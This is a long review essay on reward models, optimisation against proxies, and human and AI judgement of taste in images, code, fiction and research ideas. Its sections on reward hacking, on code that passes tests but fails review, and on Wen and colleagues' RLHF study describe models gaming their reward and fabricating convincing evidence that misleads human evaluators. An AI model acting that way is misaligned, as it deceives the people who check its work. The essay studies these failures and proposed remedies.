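An image reward model may also learn too narrow a standard. In *Position* (2026), Guo, Qian and colleagues argue that training image generators on general preferences makes them override what users ask for. They had a language model add qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours, to 300 plain captions. Image generators then made a picture from each version of the caption, and reward models chose which picture better fitted the altered caption.

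HPSv3, a recent reward model, chose correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. BLIP, an older model that matches pictures to text and has no training on preferences, was correct 96.5% of the time, so the altered captions were not too hard to understand. When the caption called for an angry face, HPSv3 picked the angry picture over the happy one 19% of the time.

Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real paintings with HPSv3. The average was 5.86, which would have ranked the paintings tenth out of twelve on a leaderboard of image generators. Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while a typical polished AI image gets between 10 and 15. The leaderboard comparison is a little unfair, since the generators worked from different prompts and a model wrote the paintings' captions afterwards. The failures on altered captions are better evidence, because both pictures were judged against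 the same request.

A developer can fairly argue that HPSv3 is meant to find what most people like, and that most users want a pleasant picture by default. Guo and colleagues accept that default, but think it should give way when a user explicitly asks for something else. They trace part of the problem to how HPSv3's makers collected preferences. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the makers trained only on pairs where the annotators were more than 95% confident as a group, which removes personal taste along with noise.

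The narrowing isn't inevitable. Google's image model Nano Banana made both attractive pictures and deliberately ugly ones on request. Among versions of the image generator Flux, the one that followed the altered captions best had learned from the preferences of one company's team instead of a general average. This fits Govindan Rangarajan's suggestion that a model should learn from a single master. But that version also started from a less heavily trained model, which may explain its flexibility.

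### Code that passes its tests

Tests give programmers unusually good scores. Project maintainers also apply a craft standard when they decide whether to merge a proposed change. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared the two.

In its first comparison, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real programming tasks. The model passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, with a margin of error of ±19 points. METR staff then reviewed its solutions for faults that tests don't catch, such as missing documentation and hard-to-maintain code.

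The larger and more recent comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), takes its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, each with tests. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so 34% would become 50%. Even so, the adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

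Taste explains only part of this gap. Maintainers rejected some changes because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but others because they broke something else or didn't fix the problem. METR also gave the models only one attempt, whereas human contributors would normally revise their work after criticism. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of passing review.

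A gap between test results and maintainers' judgements doesn't prove that optimisation caused it, because the tests may always have covered only part of what maintainers want. Blaming optimisation would require evidence that code quality fell as test scores rose, and METR's results don't look like that. Claude Sonnet 4.5's main improvement over Claude 4 Opus was in code quality. But GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so training that produces good test scores can result in quite different levels of craft.

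*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, claims that merge rates were flat over the later half of METR's data. Commenters objected that it leaves out newer models, which many programmers consider a clear step up. METR found that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference mostly disappeared when it counted only the best model at each date. The newest model in METR's study came out in September 2025, so we can infer little from the study about how often maintainers would accept code from today's models.

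Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests may reject other working solutions. METR looked for this on 27 of its problems and found it on only one.

The blinding was a good precaution because some of the gap could have been prejudice if METR's maintainers had known which changes came from AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, respondents were less willing to accept an AI-written change without further explanation than a human-written one, even when both had passed the automatic checks. For changes that only tidy existing code, 146 reviewers rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher.

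### How far the remedies help

An owner whose writers have learned what the score sheet rewards might hire a more discerning reader to fill it in, keep changing which items count, or add a deduction each time he spots a trick. Researchers have tried versions of all three.

| Remedy | What fell | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Overall quality of medical answers, compared with the untrained model | 2.26 points | 0.95 points |
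| Stronger judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | The same for science answers | 1.65 points | 0.31 points |
| Dropping half the criteria at random (Yang and colleagues) | Science score, from its peak | 21.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Evolving penalties (Baldo and colleagues) | Creative-writing score, from its peak | 4.1 points | 1.6 points |

The scales differ, so the rows can't be ranked against one another. In every row some decline remains.

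A stronger judge helps most by being harder to fool. It can't take marks off for a fault that isn't in the rubric, so the answers still got worse overall.

Rubric dropout removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at each training step, so no criterion counts every time. A trick that satisfies "well-organised" on every question then raises the reward less reliably, while an answer that is better in many respects still tends to score higher. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward tidy bullet points and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped at once only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved results further.

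However, dropout hardly changed how good the models were at their best. In the science experiment, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46%, while the run with half the criteria missing peaked at 69.8% and finished near 53%. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than either run produced by the end.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training score keeps rising. One can pay for a stronger judge to check from time to time, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. If training is teaching the model what the rubric asks for, the two likelihoods should move closer together. In all four of their main runs, this measure was at its best within 100 steps of the peak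 in the panel's score. However, it tracks the panel's rubric score, so it would not detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

Evolving penalties come closest to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory recommends. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 of the answers and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It describes each one it finds, and a judge then subtracts half a point from any answer that fits the description. On the creative-writing benchmark, the model trained this way peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, while the model trained on the reward model alone peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. Early stopping couldn't have closed that gap, because the penalties also raised the peak.

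The method can only penalise a habit after the model has acquired it, and it relies on a separate model's judgement of which habits are bad. The benchmark scores that show the improvement came from an LLM judge rather than human readers.

An alternative is to repair the reward model, which Baldo and colleagues tried for counselling. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples, each comparing a reply that had the known bad habits with one that didn't, and trained the reward model again. Its accuracy on a test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a counselling model against it, the replies again improved and then got worse, mostly because of new bad habits.

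Scores are still useful. In nearly all of these runs quality improved before it declined, and the science model that Yang and colleagues trained got much better before it got worse. The owner's sheet was also useful for a few months. A sensible user would optimise for a score only up to a point, and use a different judge to decide when to stop.

### When people adopt the score as their goal

That advice assumes somebody can still judge without the score. In "Value Capture" (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people lose this ability. Someone starts with rich values that are hard to state. She enters a setting, often an institution, that offers a simple, usually numerical version of them, and that version takes over her reasoning. A person takes up walking for her health and ends up caring about her step count. A student who came to university out of curiosity starts choosing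 courses to protect his grade average.

Value capture differs from Goodhart's law because it changes what people want. The magazine's owner still wanted good stories when high scores on the sheet no longer identified them, so he could be disappointed. A captured owner would be pleased with an average score of 17. If the editor were captured too, she would start to feel that a story is unfinished unless it ends on an image, and nobody would be left to notice that anything had gone wrong.

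Nguyen argues that institutions need measures that many people can apply in the same way, so they leave out whatever takes local knowledge or long experience to see. Numbers are also clear and easy to share, which gives them an advantage over values that take a long time to explain. When a person adopts such a measure as her own goal, she lets people who designed it for other purposes decide what she cares about.

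Measures have some merits. A beginner may need a crude goal before she can appreciate a subtle one, and a walker who aims for 10,000 steps may get healthier. Public criteria also protect people from an editor's favouritism, and the wine competitions show that we shouldn't assume an expert's unaided judgement is reliable. Nguyen can accept all this, because his complaint is about people who let the number replace the value and no longer check one against the other. Knowing how often that happens requires empirical evidence, which a philosophical account doesn't provide.

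Guo and colleagues apply the idea to image generators, and say that training replaces the goal of making aesthetic images with the goal of making high-scoring ones. The idea fits developers and users better than the model, which had no richer goal to begin with. Developers may come to treat the reward score as beauty itself. Users may learn to ask for whatever the generator does well, which Guo and colleagues call "reversed alignment". They tested models, not users, so this remains a prediction.

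People and institutions can guard against capture much as the experimenters did, by making some judgements without seeing the score. Each month, the editor could read twenty random submissions and make her choices before anyone fills in the sheet, then compare her choices with the scores. If the two increasingly disagreed, she would know that writers had learned to write for the sheet. If they came to agree completely, she would need to find out whether the sheet had improved or she had started to judge by it. A colleague who had never seen the sheet could help her decide.

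## Can human taste itself be gamed?

Suppose the owner throws the score sheet away and the editor goes back to reading every story herself. Writers now write directly for her verdict. They can still cheat her, because her accepting a story doesn't make it good. Editors do regret acceptances. She might reread a story in print and notice that its most beautiful sentences don't mean anything. A writer has gamed her taste if he wins a verdict that she would withdraw after more time with the story, or after reading enough others like it.

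### Cues, attention and easy effects

She has two hundred stories to get through, so she relies on signs of quality. Suppose that 10% of stories are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 10% of the rest have confident, polished prose. Out of 1,000 stories, 80 good ones and 90 others are polished, so a polished story has a 47% chance of being good. If software then makes every story polished, that chance falls to 10%, and she will accept too many bad stories until she notices. Her attention is also limited, so if she usually decides by page three, a writer can put all his effort into the first three pages.

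Some effects also give pleasure whether or not the story needs them. In "Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes" on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander bases a theory of bad taste on them. The blogger Nostalgebraist had read fiction by R1, a language model from early 2025, and found it full of "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that impress a reader at once. In one example, a boy's laughter spills from a broken jar and pools on the floor like amber. Alexander guesses that R1 picked up such tricks because raters with little training liked them. He defines poor taste as using the easiest tricks, which everyone naturally enjoys, so often that they irritate people with long exposure to the form.

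He compares R1's style with a Kenyan writer's account of school examinations, where pupils memorised impressive synonyms because examiners rewarded them. The pupils learned to write for marks even though the examiners read every essay themselves.

Alexander isn't sure that sophisticated taste is worth having. His small daughter gets more joy from a song about a train than he remembers getting from anything. He says that if critics rule out the easy tricks and then the moderately difficult ones, only a few connoisseurs will enjoy what is left. On this view, a reader who likes eyeball kicks and would keep liking them hasn't been fooled.

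### Approval without correctness

It is hard to show that a reader who loved a story was wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with right answers. They trained small language models for human approval, some on questions about a long passage and others on programming problems. For the questions, they used two reward models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people checking code tend to write only a few simple tests.

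Real people then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
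| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more accurate. When the trained models defended wrong answers, they fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on writing tests, which the programs often passed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

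Even in this experiment, training used a stand-in for the human judge. Using the evaluators' own verdicts would have removed the stand-in's errors but left the evaluators' blind spots. The models are now old and the time limits were short, though an editor with two hundred stories to read also has little time for each. The experiment is good evidence that people's approval can rise without the work improving. It tested correctness, so it applies most directly to the checkable parts of an editor's job, such as whether a plot holds together.

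### Lay readers and machine poems

The best-known experiments on lay taste and AI are in Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024). The experiments used five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and the first five imitations of each poet that ChatGPT 3.5 produced. When 1,634 people guessed which poems humans had written, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated ten of the poems and scored the AI poems about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale. According to a Nature Asia press release, Porter and Machery think readers found the AI poems easier to understand and, because they expected to like human poems more, took their own preference as a sign of a human author.

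Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, read all fifty imitations and found no original thought, metaphor or phrase, with one arguable exception. He also found a crude way to spot them, which is to attribute a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule is right about 88% of the time, so the readers missed a fairly obvious pattern.

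Most of the readers rarely read poetry, and Davis grants that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. He adds that the human poets chosen were difficult, and that Longfellow or Frost might have done better. He also recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names, and many praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes while sneering at Gerard Manley Hopkins and D. H. Lawrence. Noyes hadn't tuned his poem to the students' preferences, so readers can prefer the easier poem even when nobody has optimised against their taste.

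### Do trained readers hold out longer?

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared lay readers with experts. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 admired authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three AI models got the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

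In a second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table gives the approximate share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage.

| | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
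| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

(The published odds ratios look more dramatic. The 8.16 for experts judging style corresponds to 74%, because it divides the AI's odds of winning, 0.74/0.26, by the human's, 0.26/0.74, which squares them. The first column reverses that calculation.)

The experts preferred human writing to that of prompted models, apparently in part because they disliked a recognisable machine style. The more likely a detection program called Pangram rated a passage to be AI-written, the less the experts liked it. General readers showed no such dislike. Among the experts, the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link. Fine-tuning removed most of the machine style. Pangram caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the experts slightly preferred the fine-tuned passages to human writing. Their agreement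 about quality also rose from 0.41 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they weren't just guessing. The general readers barely agreed with one another in either round.

### Fooled, or right?

The experts may have been correct about which 450-word passage was better written. Fine-tuning trained the model to write like authors whom literary readers already admired, without using the experts' verdicts. Many people learn to write by imitating such authors, and a student who improved this way wouldn't have gamed her teachers.

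That doesn't make the model a better writer than the humans. A short passage can't show whether a plot holds up, and the human writers were imitating someone else's voice. The comparison also used only 30 passages from the fine-tuned model, each compared with three human ones, so a few lucky outputs would strongly affect the result.

The two explanations predict different reasons for an expert to change her mind about a passage. If she rereads it slowly and finds that its central metaphor is empty, the passage had fooled her. If she changes her mind only when she learns that a machine wrote it, she was wrong about the maker, but everything she praised is still on the page. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's later interviews, trained writers lost confidence after preferring AI prose, but we can't tell from the interviews which kind of mistake they had made, if any.

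### What people believe about the maker

Porter and Machery also told some readers whether AI or a person had written each poem, though not always truthfully. Readers who believed a poem came from AI rated it 0.81 points lower than readers who believed a person wrote it. However, the "human" label named a famous poet, so some of this gap may be due to the reputation of poets like Shakespeare.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 participants one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a label naming an unknown human author, a label naming Claude, or no label. The average ratings out of 7 were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37. Chance could explain the differences, but the study was too small to rule out a modest penalty for the AI label. The labels had a large effect on how long people thought the story took to write, typically 148 minutes for the "human" story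 and 6 for the "AI" story. Those who guessed longer times tended to enjoy the story more. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI.

When a picture has no label, people guess whether a human made it, and that guess either influences or is influenced by how much they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a public test that Alexander ran in 2024, in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. People were about 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to everyone else, and the figure was almost the same for AI-made favourites. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those people believed that a person had made it. The test used fairly good AI images, because Alexander had screened out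 those with obvious defects.

Chen and colleagues can't say whether people liked the pictures because they seemed human-made or thought them human-made because they liked them. If the second is true, people were treating being moved by a picture as a sign that a person made it, which is one more cue that used to work and that a machine can now satisfy.

### Prize juries

In 2026, 7,806 stories competed for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), a team of readers made the first cuts and a panel of five judges helped narrow the field to five regional winners. A judge called the language of one winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, "sublime", but other readers thought the phrasing was typical of ChatGPT. ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the AI detector Pangram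 classed the story as entirely AI-written and flagged two of the other four regional winners, but no winner from before 2025.

Nazir denied using AI and said that childhood memories had inspired the story, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, said it was satisfied that he hadn't used AI and gave him the overall prize in June. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, but those passages were all by writers trained in American writing programmes. The Kenyan writer whom Alexander discusses complained that people mistake the formal English he learned at school for ChatGPT's. A detector's verdict can't settle whether a particular story was written by AI, so this prize shouldn't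 count as a case of judges mistaking AI writing for human work.

The dispute shows that people can read the same sentences as sublime or as stock effects. Two of the prominent accusers write about or study AI, so they had probably read much more model output than most literary judges. Their reaction fits Alexander's view that tricks grate after repeated exposure, though they may also have been quicker to suspect AI authorship.

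Japan's Hoshi Award allows AI, so writers have less reason to hide it. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that the organisers counted 491 of the latest round's 2,107 entries (23%) as partly AI-created, and that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. At that rate, only about one of the four would be expected to have used it. But one of the three apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease, and another extensively rewrote ChatGPT's output. These results are easier to explain by writers choosing and revising well than by anyone tricking the judges.

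Some critics would object to a machine-made winner even if it were excellent. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, criticises a French prize for machine-made novels. Her objection is about whom a prize should honour, so a reader could share it and still admire the novels.

### Tiring of a trick

If repeated exposure weakens a trick, judges should become less susceptible to it over time, and those who read the most should do so first. Suppose a trick loses 5% of its remaining force each time a reader meets it. After 14 encounters, about half its force is left. An editor who meets it ten times a day reaches that point on the second day, while someone who meets it once a month takes more than a year. This would explain why experts turned against prompted AI while general readers still liked it.

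It also shows that this defence is limited, because tiring of one trick doesn't protect a judge against the next. When fine-tuning removed the clichés, the experts' resistance disappeared too. A judge keeps up only if she tires of tricks faster than writers or developers can replace them.

Feedback can speed up learning. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of texts, one human and one AI. They found the human text more readable only about 30% of the time, yet tended to assume that the more readable text was human. Those who were told after each answer whether they were right partly gave up this assumption. However, they were learning to identify authors, which is a different skill from judging writing.

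A judge can also overcorrect. The Week lists frequent em dashes among the supposed signs of AI writing, and a novelist who has always used them may now lose readers who would have enjoyed her book two years ago, even though her sentences are no worse.

None of these studies followed the same readers long enough to see their taste change. The editor could test for this on a small scale by putting her six chosen stories away for a month, then rereading each among a dozen others that use similar effects. If she no longer wants one of her six, she may have seen through it, or she may just be sick of the other twelve. To find out which, she would have to leave it for another month and reread it on its own.

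## Can a model learn to judge and make good work?

An editor might want a model to predict which stories she will accept, to choose the one-page outlines that will become good stories once somebody writes them, or to write a good story itself. A model may have one of these abilities without the others. If it predicted her decisions perfectly, it would repeat every acceptance she later regretted, and if it chose well among outlines, it might still write dull stories. Researchers call all three abilities "taste", which makes it easy to mistake success at predicting an editor's decisions for success at choosing or writing.

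### From a formula to examples

People tried to turn taste into a calculation long before anyone could train a model. In *Aesthetic Measure* (1933), the American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed the formula

M = O / C,

where M is a thing's aesthetic value, O its order and C its complexity. For a polygon, C is the number of straight lines that contain its sides, and O adds up points for qualities such as symmetry and balance. A square resting on one side has four lines and scores 6 for order, so M is 1.5, the highest value among the 90 polygons he ranked.

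The psychologist Hans Eysenck later studied which shapes people preferred, and proposed multiplying order by complexity instead of dividing, as Birkhoff had. They used the same two measures but disagreed about whether complexity helps or hurts. Anyone who writes a rule by hand has to settle such questions in advance, whereas a learning system can adjust its answer until it fits people's choices.

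### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as a record of scientists' choices. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and impact as a paper's expected number of citations.

1. They took 2.1 million preprints and formed 720,341 pairs. The papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations than the other.
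2. They trained a language model as a judge. It read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and named the paper it expected to have more citations. Training reinforced the answers that were right.
3. They trained another model to generate ideas. It read a highly cited paper and proposed several follow-up studies, and the judge compared each proposal with all the others. An idea that beat five of seven rivals would earn a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

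After training, the best judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7%. GPT-5.4, without special training for the task, scored 81.6%, so close that chance could explain the difference. An answer counted only if the model named the same paper when the pair appeared in the opposite order, so random guessing would score 25% and always naming the first paper would score 0. The smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of that improvement must have come from answering more consistently, which has little to do with taste.

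The best judge was also right about 83.1% of pairs published in 2025, after the period its training data covered. Versions trained only on computer science improved in mathematics and physics too. The gains remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer scientist, so the judge wasn't just favouring work from prominent laboratories.

Hassabis suggested that a machine would probably have to run its own experiments to acquire scientific taste. This judge ran none, but it had an easier task than a scientist choosing next year's project, because an abstract reports what a finished study found. The pairs also included no close calls, where people most need taste.

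### Quality or attention?

Citations may measure attention more than quality. Scientists cite fashionable work and work they have heard of. Tong and colleagues tested their judge on 599 pairs labelled by Altmetric scores, which summarise how much attention a paper gets online. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% before training to 86.3% after. They count this as evidence that the judge's skill carries over to other measures, but we should also expect this result if the judge had learned to spot papers that attract attention.

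A better reply is that training helped even more with peer review, where reviewers read most papers before the wider field has reacted to them. On 611 pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the judge's accuracy at predicting which paper had the higher review scores rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. The gains also persisted when both papers in a pair were about similar topics, so the judge can't simply have learned which topics are popular. I think it probably learned some of what reviewers value and some of what makes papers spread, but we can't determine the proportions from these experiments.

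Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations are a joint verdict, but anyone who publishes can contribute, qualified or not, and a paper from 2025 has had very little time to outlast a fashion. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first.

The idea generator is harder to assess. After training, its larger version won 81.5% of comparisons with the model it was trained from, according to a majority vote of three language models. When Tong and colleagues trained the generator using a judge that had never trained on citations, it still won 73.0%. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore didn't depend on anything the judge had learned from scientists. Against three leading models, the generator won an average of 54.2% of comparisons. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so these figures only show how language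 models rated the proposals and don't establish whether they were good.

### One researcher's taste

Citations pool the preferences of a whole field. Two experiments have instead trained models on individual researchers' choices, which is closer to the apprenticeship that Govindan Rangarajan suggested.

In Fan, Wang and colleagues' *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of research proposals for training and another 10 for testing. A language model first scored every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, depth and generality. The system then predicted a researcher's choice from a weighted sum,

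U = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆ + adjustments,

where each d is the difference between the two proposals on one criterion, each w is how much that criterion matters, and the adjustments come from conditional rules. If U is positive, the system predicts that the researcher will choose the first proposal.

The "hindsight" in the title is used during training, before the system adapts to any individual. A teacher model is given information about what happened after a study began, including later papers and citations. If a proposal got a high novelty score only because it contained a claim of novelty, the teacher can tighten the scoring instructions to require evidence. The scoring model gets the improved instructions but never the later evidence, so it can judge new proposals whose outcomes are unknown. Training produces a set of weights and rules for researchers in general, which the system then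 adjusts to fit each person's 15 choices.

The full system scored 0.693 on the test comparisons, and the best rival method scored 0.642. A perfect score is 1, and choices count for more when researchers were more confident about them. But the general weights and rules, with no knowledge of the individual, scored 0.680. With only 70 test comparisons, adjusting for individual taste added about one correct answer. Fan and colleagues describe two researchers who made opposite choices about the same proposals, and the full system predicted more of those conflicts than a version that only changed the weights. So individual differences exist, but 15 comparisons are hardly enough to learn them.

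In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected far more ratings from each person. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. Three language models, which the team also calls researchers, rated the same ideas. The team trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings, then tested how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as each of the two people did.

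| Source of the training ratings | Agreement with PhD researcher 1 | Agreement with PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The reward models predicted each person's ratings best when trained on that person's own ratings, but training on the other person's ratings worked nearly as well, so most of what they learned was common to both people. Training on language models' ratings worked much less well. Part of that gap may be because the reward models trained on language models' ratings also read a literature review, while those trained on people's ratings didn't. Still, a developer who substitutes a language model for a researcher's taste should check how well its ratings match the researcher's.

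### A good predictor can be a poor teacher

For each reward model, Gu and colleagues then trained a small model to generate ideas that would score highly. Each of the two PhD researchers blindly compared ideas from the model trained on their own taste with ideas from GPT-4.1, which is much older than today's best models. One preferred the small model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce a result of 19 or more about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence. Gu and colleagues didn't test whether either researcher preferred the model trained on their own taste to the one trained on the other's.

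Gu and colleagues' more informative experiment used GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. The full training method combined Terra's learned taste with a separate quality judge's penalties for faults such as unsupported claims and studies that nobody could carry out. Terra preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons when the quality judge was removed, and in 51 of 76 when Terra's taste was removed instead. General checks on quality thus contributed more than individual taste, even though Terra was also the "researcher" whose taste the generator had trained on.

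The reward model ordered 77% of Terra's pairs correctly, but optimising for its scores without other checks produced ideas that Terra rarely chose. *Writing-Zero* found a similar problem with fiction.

Choosing among poor ideas didn't help much either. Gu and colleagues had an untrained model produce eight ideas for each request and used Terra's reward model to pick the best. Terra chose the trained generator's idea over this pick in 60 of 76 cases, the same rate as against a single untrained attempt. That fits Lemmer-Webber's remark that someone directing a language model is choosing among averages.

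### Teaching a model an expert's reasons

A preference shows what an expert chose but not why. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, tried to pass on the reasons. They first asked annotators to score fiction on a branching tree of qualities, but this failed because annotators couldn't trace a judgement such as "this paragraph does not work as a whole" to any one branch. Instead, they had a skilled questioner talk with an expert about decisions in a story and keep asking about steps the expert had skipped. These conversations produced about 100 written chains of reasoning, which Zou and Xu used to train a small language model.

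They left out reactions such as "this sentence doesn't read right" because the expert couldn't turn them into reusable reasoning. A defender of irreducibility would expect the training to miss just these reactions.

The test had 20 questions about fiction, each with a better and a worse way to continue a story. Zou and Xu used the model's probabilities to measure how much more the context favoured the better option. Training raised the average from 14.37 to 23.94, but 20 factual questions showed no such improvement. The p-value was 0.041, so chance alone would produce a rise this consistent about 4% of the time. But Zou and Xu had tested the model at seven points during training and chose which point to report partly by its p-value on this same test. Only two of the seven p-values were below 0.05. The average rose at all seven points, so the result is promising, but it needs testing on new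 questions.

Nobody judged the trained model's writing. Zou and Xu argue that this wasn't necessary, because a language model uses the same probabilities to assess a sentence as to write one. In people, they say, reading and writing use different mental systems, so someone can have sharp taste and still write badly.

The premise is roughly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can rank sentences correctly and still rarely write the good ones. Suppose it gives a fine sentence a probability of two in a million and a clumsy one a probability of one in a million. The ranking is correct, but when the model writes, it will almost always produce something else. Zou and Xu's own figures illustrate the problem. After training, their model gave each small piece of text in real published fiction only about half the probability it had before. They attribute this to the model narrowing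 towards the style of its training examples. That may be correct, but if so, better judgement of pairs doesn't guarantee better prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned fiction is stronger evidence that models can learn to write well from examples, because experts read it.

### What taste benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built one from 250 pairs of works, covering visual art, branding, books and technical design. Three experts judged which work in each pair was better. Wu and colleagues then looked for ways to score well without taste and found three faults in their test.

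- The better work came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program that always chose the first one would score 95.6%.
- File names gave the answer away. A program that looked only for telltale words in them would score 91.2%.
- Most pairs were too easy. The experts agreed unanimously on 247 of the 250, and all five models that Wu and colleagues tested scored 100% on books, branding and technical design, even after the order had been shuffled.

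Shuffling the order and renaming the files fixes the first two faults. Easy pairs are harder to replace because experts tend to disagree about difficult ones, which may then have no right answer to score against. In the Human Creativity Benchmark, professionals agreed about obvious flaws but much less about competent work. A test made only of pairs that experts agree on may therefore measure whether a model can spot flaws. If every model gets full marks in a subject, Wu and colleagues advise treating that subject as unmeasured rather than solved.

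In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can produce good designs. They wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other work, without specifying how the designs should look. Six image models each made one design per brief. A language model then scored these designs and the original winners on five qualities, without being told which were which.

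Posters by a model called ArtArk averaged 79.6 out of 100, slightly ahead of the prizewinning posters' 78.3. This result calls for caution because the same language model prepared the briefs and did the scoring, no designers checked its scores, and the benchmark's code sits in an online account called ArtArk-AI. The ranking also depends on how much originality counts. It makes up 30% of the total, and the prizewinners would lead if it made up more than about 43%.

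All six models scored below the prizewinners on originality. On posters, the gap ranged from 5.8 points for ArtArk to 15.7 for GPT-Image-2.5 Flare. This finding is more believable than ArtArk's overall win because it goes against the model that the benchmark otherwise favours. Selection may explain part of the gap, since juries had picked the winners from many entries while each model had a single attempt. The models beat the winning posters on visual organisation, which is easier to learn from ordinary good examples.

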